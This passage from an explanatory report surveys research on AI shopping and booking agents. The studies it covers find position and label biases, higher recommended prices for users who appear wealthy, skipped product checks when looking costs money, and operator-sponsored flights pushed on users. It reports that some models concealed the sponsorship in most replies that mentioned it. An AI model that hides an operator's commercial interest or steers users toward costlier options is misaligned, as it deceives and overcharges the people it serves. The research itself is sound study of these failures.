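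The formula also gives the discount that would offset a product's position. A product in the bottom row would have to sell for exp(−1.224/1.623) = 0.47 of its original price, a 53% discount, where 1.623 is the size of the price coefficient. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, along with the share of choices the coefficients imply for each place on a page of eight identical products. An agent indifferent to position would choose each place 12.5% of the time.

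| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-row coefficient | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Odds, top row against bottom row | 3.4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Price cut that offsets the bottom row | 53% | 48% | 15% |
| Best place and its share | top row, second column: 27% | top row, first column: 37% | top row, third column: 20% |
| Worst place and its share | bottom row, first column: 3% | bottom row, third column: 4% | bottom row, second column: 6% |

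Position effects are the clearest sign in ACES of a choice that does not serve the user. A user might well want the better-known watch, but hardly anyone wants a watch because it was in the second column. The models also favour different columns, so knowing one agent's position bias does not help a user predict another's.

The effects of labels and ratings are harder to judge. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. The labels were assigned at random in the experiment, so they carried no information. On a real site they may carry some, so an agent that favours endorsed products and gives less weight to sponsored ones could be behaving sensibly. The same goes for ratings, where an extra 0.1 stars raised the chance from 10%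 to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to about 16% with the other two models.

Sellers can use these sensitivities too. In another experiment, a model acting for one seller was given sales results for the eight products and rewrote that seller's product title, using only true features. Sales did not change significantly in three-quarters of the combinations of category and buying model. In the rest they rose, and one mousepad's share of sales increased by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. Its new title moved the material, the size and "non-slip" nearer the front. The title was still accurate, so a user who checked it against the mousepad would not learn that the rewording had affected the agent's choice.

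### What an extra line in the request changes

Allouah and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to ignore position, and most of the effect remained. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The starting values differ from those in the table because they come from a repeat in September.) They describe the change for Claude Sonnet 4 as not statistically significant, but by their own figures the drop is about three standard errors, so the sentence probably had some effect, though it still left odds of 2.8 to 1 in favor of the top row.

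The effect was much larger when the prompt also mentioned that the user was price sensitive. The price coefficient then more than tripled for all three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still somewhat favored the top row, but a small discount could now outweigh that preference. By the formula above, the price cut needed to offset placement in the bottom row fell from 51% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 49% to 6% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash now slightly favored the bottom row.

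The traveller who asks for the cheapest suitable flight has therefore protected herself from part of the problem, because a position effect does the most damage when the user has given the agent nothing else to go on. But the same instruction also made the models give less weight to ratings. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 treated an extra 0.1 stars as worth a price about 32% higher; with it, about 4% higher. A user who cares about price only up to a point may therefore get a cheaper, lower-rated option than she wanted.

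Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain list of product data, the kind of feed a shop might offer agents directly. Position still affected the models' choices, so the effect does not come from misreading a picture of the page. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured first place over last by 7.5 to 1. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, by 2.9 to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third, by 2 to 1.

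### Wider tests, and a comparison with people

ACES has no human shoppers, so it cannot show whether an agent is more easily swayed than the person it replaces. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested both agents and people. Its tool, ABxLab, edits web pages before they reach the agent, so testers can run experiments on existing sites. The agent has two products open in separate tabs and puts one in the cart. Across 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, ABxLab added a line of text such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product, the other or neither. In some trials the two products had equal ratings, and in some they had equal prices as well. Thirty people recruited online each made 50 choices between the same pairs with the same added lines.

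The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being bought, for the human participants and four of the more capable models. An asterisk marks effects statistically distinguishable from zero.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 46.7* | 43.2* | 48.8* | 61.8* | 5.0 |
| Lower price | 32.5* | 32.4* | 33.8* | 24.5* | 9.4 |
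| Added line of text | 37.2* | 30.0* | 31.2* | 13.4* | 9.9* |
| Added line, equal price and rating | 55.9* | 57.2* | 55.8* | 53.3* | not tested |
| Seen first, equal price and rating | −23.5* | −13.6* | −47.4* | −5.1 | not tested |

Two small models used a crude default, the order in which products appeared, and ratings made little difference to their choices. GPT-4.1 Nano bought the first product it saw almost every time, an effect of 89 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards the second by 35 points.

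The gap between agents and people is hard to interpret. It is reasonable to prefer a higher rating when nobody has said what matters, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the ten added lines, is a real saving. Thirty people are also too few to measure small effects, and they may have considered things the experiment did not vary, such as the product's appearance. The last two rows of the table are firmer evidence. When price and rating were equal, a claim that a product was a reviewer's "top pick" or a best seller strongly affected most of the models' choices, even though the experiment assigned the claim at random.

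Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user, which changed their choices sharply rather than by degrees. Agents told that the user was on a tight budget chose the cheaper product and largely stopped attending to ratings. When told that the user did not trust expert recommendations, they nearly ignored the added lines. These results agree with those from the price-sensitive prompt in ACES, although the shops, models and number of options differed. Stating a preference is an easy and powerful way to override a default, but an agent may apply the preference more strictly than the user meant. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, which Cherep and colleagues describe on the project's website, found that edited product photographs can also shift the choices of models and people.

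*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports an earlier comparison of agents and people by the same group, in a more abstract setting. It adapted a task from research on human decisions in which the player pays to uncover information before choosing among prizes. The game included nudges, which change how options appear but not the options themselves. Weak cues that barely affected people's choices affected the models' choices much more, sometimes improving their results and sometimes worsening them. Neither asking models to reason step by step nor showing them examples of human choices reliably reduced this sensitivity. Some newer reasoning models behaved more like people, but they did so inconsistently and required a lot of computation.

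One of those nudges was a preselected option. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier preprint on the experiments by Cherep, Maes and Singh, reports that most of the models, including GPT-4o and o3-Mini, accepted this option more readily than people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted it only when shown examples of human play. Neither habit serves a user well, because the preselected option was only sometimes the best.

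In ordinary shopping nobody can say for certain which choice was wrong, so some researchers design tests with a known right answer. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a request with several requirements, one product that met them all, and others that each missed exactly one. They then added a selling point to one of the lesser products, such as a claim of 10,000 sales in the past month or a famous brand name it did not have. Models including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often switched to that product, even though they could identify the better one when the selling point was absent. The sales claim is a fairer test than some of the others, such as "Flash Sale: 90% OFF", which change the offer itself. A 90% discount is a good reason to accept a product in the wrong colour, so a model that chooses the discounted product may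 be reasoning as its user would.

### Newer models and a real catalogue

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. A small test from October 2026 by a journalist at Search Engine Journal (2026), a trade publication, covers later ones. The journalist searched the catalogue of Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, and saved the first 20 results for each of six ordinary products. Three of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, then chose from these saved lists 50 times each, with only the search words to guide them.

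The three models did not all favour the same product in any of the six searches, but each was fairly consistent in its own choices. On average, Sonnet 5 picked its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 5 89% and Haiku 4.5 67%. When the request was only "coffee beans", Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50, while the other two favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. This consistency could mislead a user who repeats a request to see whether the agent is sure. If the page stays the same, whatever biases the choice stays the same too, so the agent will probably give the same answer.

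To test for a position effect, the journalist ran eight skincare searches with the list in its original order and then reversed. Haiku 4.5 picked the catalogue's top product 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times when it came last. Sonnet 5 went from 15 to 11, a difference that could be chance. On a search for mineral sunscreen, all three models almost stopped picking the top product once it moved to the end. Position effects therefore persist, but they vary between models and searches. In the six other searches, Opus 5 picked the catalogue's first result only 20% of the time, Haiku 4.5 picked it 8% of the time, and Sonnet 5 never picked it.

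The test covers one company's models, a few lists saved on two days, and ten runs per version in the reversal. The models had no tools, so they could not look anything up, and the instruction was a few lines long. A company that sells a shopping agent adds its own instructions, which could strengthen or weaken any of these habits.

### Whether it helps to ask the agent why

An agent's explanation takes the user a few seconds to read, far less time than going through 40 offers. It would be an excellent check if it reliably revealed what influenced the agent's choice.

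An agent's stated reason sometimes does help the user see how it chose. In the catalogue test, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 often said that they had chosen a product for its reviews, and their picks were consistent with this. For a water bottle, they cited 447,221 reviews, while the seller's own page listed 6,537. Neither model could check the figure, but a user who read the reason could have checked that page in a minute. Opus 5 called its choice "safe" or "safest" in 222 of 300 picks, so a user could tell that it was buying for an imaginary average person. In 17 of 100 sunscreen picks, it said it had ruled out tints, powders or sticks, which the shopper had not asked it to do. A shopper who wanted a stick would notice that at once.

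Search Engine Journal notes that when the sunscreen moved from first place to last and the models dropped it, none of them mentioned its position. In ACES, the agents had to explain each choice before buying, and Allouah and colleagues read the explanations from runs that missed the cheapest or best-rated listing. In some, the agent treated all eight products as identical. In others, it identified the best one and bought another without saying why. In the rest, it gave a reason, for instance that a lower price might be a display error or that the "standard" price was preferable, and only these explanations let a user see what went wrong.

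An agent could instead warn the user that her request does not settle the choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models notice this. For example, if a user prefers Lisbon to Rome and Porto to Rome, a good answer would say that these preferences don't determine whether she prefers Lisbon or Porto. The paper tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model, OSS-120B, on matched questions, some that the stated preferences settled and some that they didn't. Accuracy was much lower on the unsettled questions, and near zero in several settings.

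When a request left something unspecified, the models mostly made an assumption. When asked to compare two bundles of items, all four models nearly always preferred the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held one item and the other held 20. Few responses flagged this as an assumption, and when Hosseini and colleagues counted those that did as correct, the gap in scores hardly changed. In related tasks, models that appeared to be aiming for a particular kind of solution often picked one that did not qualify, so even a sincere-looking statement of method does not guarantee the result.

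Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped models detect missing preferences in many cases, but on one type of question it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the preferences were sufficient to decide. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B already tended to give up too early on such questions. Inviting an agent to ask about missing preferences will therefore probably catch more silent assumptions, but also lead to some needless questions. The experiments used rankings in a structured format and involved no real purchases.

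A user might also ask in advance what the agent tends to favour. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared what models said about trust with how they placed bets. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 across 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions from both the expert and the algorithm, with the outcomes, and bet on one of the two. The better predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. Most models bet on the algorithm too often. When the task was to predict students' performance, they chose it 70% of the time.

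The two answers do not directly contradict each other, because the trust question came without a track record. But many of the models also bet on the algorithm when the record they were shown favoured the human, which their stated trust would not have predicted. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. The newer models picked the stronger predictor much more reliably, and the average gap in stated trust was close to zero. The remaining mismatch was slight and reversed, as the models now favoured algorithms more in what they said than in how they bet. It would therefore be out of date to claim that models generally say one thing and do the opposite. Users still have little reason to rely on a model's description of its own leanings, because models' leanings and how these relate to their choices both changed within about 18 months.

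Reading the agent's reasons is therefore worth a few seconds, mainly to catch a wrong assumption about the user or a doubtful fact. A sensible explanation is weak evidence that the agent chose well, because the agent can give an equally sensible explanation when the option's position drove the choice.

### How far the tests can trace a default to training

Because of random assignment, any rise in a product's share when it is labeled "Overall Pick" can be attributed to the label, but this result applies only to the model, prompt and page tested. The experiment cannot show why the model responds to labels. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the training data and reward signals, but they did not vary either.

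The ACES formula is even less informative about brands, because its θ combines the brand with the title, the picture and any other feature visible in the listing. Claude Sonnet 4 may favour the Fitbit Inspire because of its pretraining or later tuning, or because the listing describes a suitable watch. Swapping the brand names would separate the effect of the name from that of the product, but would not show which stage of training produced the preference for the name.

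During the study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. With the same products on offer, one Fitbit watch's share of the model's choices fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a slight tendency to choose from the bottom row became a clear tendency to choose from the top. Something Google did between the versions changed these defaults. It could have been new training text, new tuning or a change in how the model processes images, but outsiders cannot tell which.

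Finding out whether an agent's shopping habits come from pretraining or later tuning requires an experiment that varies both. A researcher could take two models with different pretraining, tune each separately on the same two datasets, and test the four resulting models in the same shop. A preference for top-row products or famous watches would come mainly from pretraining if it depended on the pretrained model whatever the tuning, and mainly from tuning if it depended on the tuning data. Parikh's comparison of models saved after each training stage, described earlier, does part of this for brand recommendations. Neither ACES nor ABxLab includes such an experiment for purchases, so the account of how training produces an agent's shopping habits remains a plausible inference.

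A user doesn't need to know where the position effect came from to choose a remedy, because stating a budget reduces it whatever the source. The source matters more to developers, because filtering the pretraining text and changing the tuning data are different jobs with very different costs.

### How many runs it takes to see a default

The difference between 45% and 25% for one watch is large, and it is still invisible to someone who buys one watch. The usual formula for the number of runs needed per model to tell two shares apart is

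n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.45 and 0.25 the formula gives 7.84 × 0.435 / 0.04, or 86 runs for each model and 172 for the pair. Smaller differences cost far more. Telling 30% from 25% takes about 1,250 runs per model.

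A single purchase provides very little of this information. Suppose a user knows that her agent runs on one of two models, one that buys the Fitbit 45% of the time and one that buys it 25% of the time, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If the agent buys the Fitbit, the probability that it runs on the first model rises from 50% to 64%. She still doesn't know whether another watch would have suited her better.

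Running the test herself wouldn't be worth it either. At one minute per run and the 25p a minute used earlier, 172 runs would cost her £43 of her time, perhaps as much as the watch. Testing for a position effect can take fewer runs, but it requires moving products around the page, which a customer cannot do. Claude Sonnet 4 picks the product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the product in the best place 27% of the time, and about 38 runs with the product in each place would be enough to detect that difference.

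Testing costs less per user when it is done on behalf of many people. A tester who spends £1,000 on a model with 100,000 users spends a penny on each. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show each model's sensitivity to position, price, ratings and labels instead of ranking the models from best to worst. Each profile would need a date as well as a model version, because a model's choices can change while its name stays the same. Between August and September 2025, the top-row odds for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.4:1 to 1.9:1, although the model name, prompt and products had not changed.

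## Tests of how far explicit instructions are followed

A user can check an agent's choice against an explicit instruction. If she asked for the cheapest stapler, a cheaper one on the same page proves the agent wrong. In ACES, the agents almost never failed when exactly one of the eight products met the request. But ACES made instructions easy to follow because the agent knew nothing about the user, every relevant detail was on the page, and no company had asked it to favour a particular seller. Agents followed instructions less reliably in studies from 2026 that changed these conditions.

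### When the agent knows how rich the user is

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested what an agent recommends when it can read about its user's finances. They built three catalogues of 200 options each: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month), and computer science doctoral programmes, whose net cost ranged from $61,000 a year down to minus $20,000, meaning the student is paid.

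The study also used 32 fictional users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two levels, and every combination appeared once (2⁵ = 32). Each of the 16 rich profiles therefore had a poor counterpart that was otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in what the agent recommended to the two groups came from the financial attribute.

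Each user made four requests. For flights, these were "Find me a flight", "Find the cheapest", "Most comfortable" and "Under $200", a limit that about a quarter of the flights met. The agent searched the catalogue and recommended five options. In most runs it could also look up the user's attributes or open her emails, but it didn't have to. Testing every user's requests with five different opening lines each, 13 models, three catalogues and 13 levels of access to personal information took 324,480 runs. A small baseline without personal information brought the total to about 325,000.

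The main result is a gap:

Δ = average price recommended to rich profiles − average price recommended to poor profiles

where the price in each run is the mean of the five recommended options. The table gives the gap for flights in six of the models, averaged over the four requests.

| | Full profile | Finances hidden | Employment hidden | All ten emails | Only two emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
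| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $59 | $248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $91 | $175 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $1 | $220 | $55 | $220 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $23 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $41 | $149 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $5 | $13 |

For insurance, the gap with the full profile ranged from $17 a month for the smallest model to $284 for Claude Opus 4.8. The doctoral programmes that Opus 4.8 recommended to rich profiles cost $3,467 a year more. Five of the 39 combinations of model and catalogue gave no reliable result because the models, all Gemini, too often recommended options that were not in the catalogue.

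Models given personal information about the user recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for rich profiles and $51 less for poor ones than in runs where they knew nothing about the user. The models had no instruction to take wealth into account.

Hiding the finances almost closed the gap, but hiding other attributes had mixed effects. When employment was hidden, the flight gap widened in 12 of the 13 models, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. When health was hidden, the flight gap narrowed in ten models, though never by much in dollars. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other attributes sometimes dilute the effect of the financial one. A user who hides her job title but leaves her bank balance visible may therefore widen the gap slightly.

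The agent treated rich and poor users differently even when it had to infer their wealth from emails instead of reading it in a field marked "wealth". Each inbox held ten messages, two for each attribute, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. The message titled "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, listed capital gains of $847,000 for the rich version of Alex and wages of $31,400 for the poor version. There was no significant gap when the agent could see only the subject lines. When it could open all ten messages, the flight gap was about a third as large as with the full profile.

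The gap was often larger when agents were limited to two messages than with all ten, because they chose which ones to read. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of those runs. Capping how much an agent reads is therefore a poor way to protect privacy. The size of the effect in a real inbox is unknown, since few people have inboxes in which a fifth of the messages are about their wealth.

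An agent may also look up a user's finances without acting on what it finds. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of the runs where it had access to the full profile, yet its recommendations hardly changed. A user who sees such a lookup in her agent's trajectory has a reason to check the prices, but cannot conclude that it affected them.

### Whether richer users simply want more comfort

A difference of $198 is not obviously a fault. People with more money often buy better seats, and "Find me a flight" doesn't specify what kind of seat to book. An agent that chooses based on what it knows about the user may serve her better than one that uses the same default for everyone. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that richer users might prefer the more expensive options, and they measured prices, not whether anyone was worse off.

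If that were the whole explanation, the gap should vanish when the user asks for the cheapest flight, because she has now said what she wants. It nearly vanished for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). But Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 for rich profiles and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208, although both groups had made the same request from the same catalogue.

These figures are averages over five recommendations, so a small gap may not affect a user who takes the first suggestion. A $20 difference, for example, could come from one flight at the bottom of the list that costs $100 more. Gemini's $208 gap is too large to come from one flight, because replacing one flight in a list of five can raise the average by at most (883 − 91)/5, or $158. At least some of the lists must therefore have differed in two or more places. The $208 is the difference between the two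 groups, not the amount by which a rich user overpaid, although the paper's discussion section describes it as the excess over the cheapest option.

Gemini's choices may still be defensible, because "cheapest" often means "cheapest acceptable" and a rich traveller may not accept two stops. Priyanshu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may interpret the word relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably. A human assistant might do the same but would probably tell the user, which the models rarely did. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent finds three emails about finance and recommends a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket is available. Without a warning, the user has to search for herself to learn about the cheaper ticket.

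The size of the catalogue does not explain the gap either. Searching 200 flights is harder than searching the eight products in ACES, but that difficulty would have affected rich and poor profiles alike.

The request for the most comfortable flight also tests the defence. It raised the recommended prices for both groups, but a poor user who asked for comfort was still offered cheaper flights than a rich user who used the same words. A similar difference may matter more for doctoral programmes, where rich profiles tended to get higher-ranked programmes and poor profiles tended to get fully funded ones. A poor applicant may need full funding, but she could also miss a better programme that she would have found a way to pay for. The experiment did not measure either outcome.

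The numeric limit narrowed the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. With the instruction "Under $200", the gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. The limit itself explains some of this, because if every recommended flight costs between $91 and $200, the average prices for two users cannot differ by more than $109, whatever the agent has inferred about them.

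The experiment involved no real users or purchases. Each run was a single request, the profiles were either clearly rich or clearly poor, and the operator's instructions to the agent were neutral. Priyanshu and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore the profile, so it is unclear whether a user could fix the problem by asking. The experiment supports hiding her finances from the agent instead, but that requires an agent that can't read her inbox.

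### When the agent economises on looking

An agent can also miss the cheapest option because it never found out which option that was. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab to study this. Their working paper, revised in October 2026, has not been peer-reviewed, and the figures here come from a report on it by Market Business News, a business news site.

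Eight models chose between coffee products, and each had to request every piece of information separately. Suppose a 250-gram bag costs £4 and a one-kilogram bag costs £13. The larger bag is cheaper by weight, at £13 a kilogram against £16. An agent that requests the prices but not the weights will pick the wrong bag if the user wanted the best value.

Wadi and Ma varied whether the goal specified the lowest price by weight or used vaguer wording, and whether each inspection was free or carried a simulated charge of $10. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

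| | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

Vague wording lowered the success rate by only five percentage points when inspection was free, but by 54 when there was a charge for it. The charge lowered the success rate by 60 points with the vague goal and by 11 with the specific one. With a vague goal and a charge for inspection, the models often skipped the package weight and the cents in the price. Because listing dollars and cents separately is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field. The models could still leave out the weight.

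Here the agent saves effort by not checking the products, just as the user in the earlier theory saved effort by not checking the agent. The two effects can add up. For example, a busy user might write a short request so vague that her agent checks less, and then not check the result herself.

The agents' behavior can be defended. *Paying to Know* (2026), a paper on markets in which agents would buy product information, describes the sensible rule for an agent with a budget, which is to buy the fact that offers the most value for its price and stop when the next one is worth less than it costs. No fact about a bag of coffee is likely to save the buyer $10. If the user really had to pay the charge, an agent that looked at almost nothing would be serving her well, and the 83% would be the odd result, since those agents kept paying for information that cost more than it could save. The specific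 goal apparently worked by making clear which fact was essential.

Whether the 29% counts as a failure therefore depends on who pays for the agent to look. Commercial assistants do not charge shoppers $10 to read a label, but reading uses tokens, and the business that runs the agent often decides how many it may use. Telling the agent to be economical might produce a milder version of the same effect, with the business saving money and the user getting a worse purchase. Tool-Lab does not test this, and its $10 charge is far larger than the cost of reading a product page.

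This kind of failure is unusually easy to spot in a trajectory, because the user can search the record for one word. If the agent never asked for the weight, and the weight appears nowhere else, the agent cannot have compared prices by weight. Tests that score only the final choice can miss this, since an agent in Tool-Lab that skips the weight may still pick the right bag by luck. *ZebraArena* (2026), which introduces a simulated environment for studying how agents use tools, criticises existing tests for concentrating on final accuracy and giving little help in analysing when and how efficiently an agent gathers information.

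### When the operator has a favourite

An agent may receive instructions from others besides its user. A company that runs a booking assistant can add its own in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and which the user normally cannot see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used system prompts to test how 23 models behave when the company earns more from some airlines than from others.

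The system prompt asked the model to prioritise flights from airlines that paid the company a commission. Wu and colleagues worded this as a suggestion, so the model could decline without disobeying. A user then asked the model to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight was nearly twice as expensive. The sponsoring airlines changed at random between runs, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. Each model answered 100 times for each type of user and each level of reasoning.

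Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Two other wordings of the suggestion made no significant difference. As in *Et Tu, Brute?*, the models recommended more expensive options to users who seemed better off. They suggested the sponsored flight to these users 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% for users whose request implied a low income.

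The user in this experiment had not asked for a low price, so the operator's suggestion was the only explicit preference between the two flights. A model that followed it did not break any instruction from the user. The experiment measures how a model weighs an operator's hint against what the user would obviously like. Favoring the hint is a different failure from returning an expensive flight to someone who asked for the cheapest.

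In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave the models the user's wealth and the commission rate, and separated their influence with the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β · (c_n − c_s)/w + γ · r · c_s

Here c_n and c_s are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The β term reflects how much the extra cost burdens the user. If the fares are $200 and $390, the extra $190 is nearly half the wealth of someone with $400 and about a thousandth of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The γ term reflects what the company earns, and α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight when neither matters. Most models tended to recommend the sponsored flight by default and did so less often when the extra cost was a heavy burden on the user, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission.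 Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, they recommended the more expensive one in 21% of runs on average.

The models also responded differently to firmer instructions. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many did not stop recommending it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended it much less often than before, whether it was told to serve the customer, the company or both. This benefits the customer, but it means that this model was not following the instructions either.

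In a second experiment, the user did give an explicit instruction, asking the agent to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in more than a quarter of runs. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of runs and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Mentioning another flight does not breach the instruction and might help a traveller, but this one was substantially more expensive. On average, the models did not disclose that it was sponsored in 65% of the replies that mentioned it. They left out its price in 21%, mostly because of a few older or weaker models. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the replies and found no false statements about either flight.

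A user's ticket shows whether the agent booked the airline she named, but not that a commission prompted the alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it concealed the sponsorship in at least 95% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, so users can't take a fair description as a sign that the agent has disclosed a sponsorship.

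Users may be able to avoid most sponsored recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the evaluation on ten open models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the two original models that were still available. Adding this request, about thirty tokens long, to the user's message cut the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the other two. None of the twelve was among the strongest models of 2026. The paper also reports three previously unnoticed errors in the replication's own software. Each had moved a result by tens of percentage points, which is a reason for some caution about exact rates in tests of this kind.

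The assistant in this experiment is more like a booking agent run by a travel site that earns a commission on each sale than like the big chatbots, as their companies describe them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews the platforms' documentation and finds mostly labelled advertisements separate from the answer, such as those below ChatGPT's replies for some users, while Anthropic states that Claude will carry no advertisements.

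### What makes an instruction checkable

An instruction is checkable if the user could find a fact showing that the agent broke it. The instruction's wording determines what that fact is.

| Wording | What would show a breach | Where the user would find it |
|---|---|---|
| "an affordable flight" | nothing definite | nowhere |
| "no more than £150 in total" | a higher total | the receipt |
| a named airline | a different airline | the ticket |
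| "the cheapest suitable flight" | a cheaper flight that is also suitable | the other offers, as they stood when the agent searched |

The word "affordable" lets the agent justify almost any purchase, since a $601 ticket is affordable for someone with $847,000 in capital gains. "Cheapest" is precise only once the user has said which flights count. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), a comparison of ways for agents to shop across several websites, includes tasks to find the cheapest valid offer, and notes that the agent must work out which products qualify before comparing prices. The word "suitable" in the Lisbon request leaves the agent to decide which flights qualify.

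*EComAgentBench* (2026), a test for shopping agents, copies product attributes into its requests exactly as they appear in the catalogue so that a program can check each one. One request for a wireless charger requires the "Operating System" to be "2-COIN", which is checkable but useless. It makes more sense for users to be precise about the details they would be annoyed to get wrong.

A numeric limit also caps how much the user can overspend. If the cheapest qualifying flight costs £109, an agent that respects a limit of £150 can overspend by at most £41. A limit of £120 reduces that to £11, but a limit of £100 rules out every qualifying flight. The user seldom knows the lowest price in advance, so a quick look at current fares before she writes the request may be more useful than a long check afterwards. She should also say what the limit includes, because a £148 fare with a £45 bag fee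 comes to £193, which is over the £150 limit.

Take a vague version of the Lisbon request:

"Book me an affordable flight to Lisbon on 12 June, not too early. I'll have a bag."

A checkable version might read:

"Book one seat from Manchester to Lisbon on 12 June, leaving between 12:00 and 18:00. The total, including a cabin bag and all fees, must be no more than £150. Take the qualifying flight with the lowest total. If none qualifies, buy nothing and tell me. Before you pay, show me the five lowest totals in a table, with the airline and departure time."

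The stated times prevent "after noon" from being read as the middle of the afternoon. The rule for choosing among qualifying flights is needed because a price limit alone would allow any ticket up to £150. The agent is told to buy nothing if no flight meets the limit, because it might otherwise exceed it. The table comes before payment, when corrections are still free.

The rewritten request also makes the full comparison much quicker. Judging whether the £118 ticket was the best of 40 offers took 40 minutes because every offer might have been better in some respect. Now that the user has settled on price, the agent is wrong if any cheaper flight qualifies, so she only has to check offers with an advertised fare below £118. If there are six, the check takes six minutes. If half of all tickets are £10 worse than the best offer, as assumed earlier, and the whole difference is in the price,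 the check saves about 83p a minute. Her time is worth 25p a minute, so the comparison she was right to skip before is now worth making.

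## Automated judges of task completion

The traveller could have a program do even this six-minute check. Developers need such programs more than she does, because they have to score thousands of runs to test and train an agent. They can have a script test the state the agent left behind, pay a person to read the trajectory, or have a language model read it.

### Scripts that test the end state

*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a script as a fixed function that scores the final state of a system, for instance by checking a file, inspecting the browser or running some Python code. The score does not depend on how the agent worked or what it claims to have done. For the Lisbon ticket, a script would look up the booking in the airline's database and compare its route, date and price with values somebody entered beforehand. It always returns the same verdict for the same final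 state, and it costs almost nothing to run.

Some tests don't check the end state. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers, grade the state after the run. MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, instead grades a change by the request the agent sent, without reading the record afterward to confirm that it changed.

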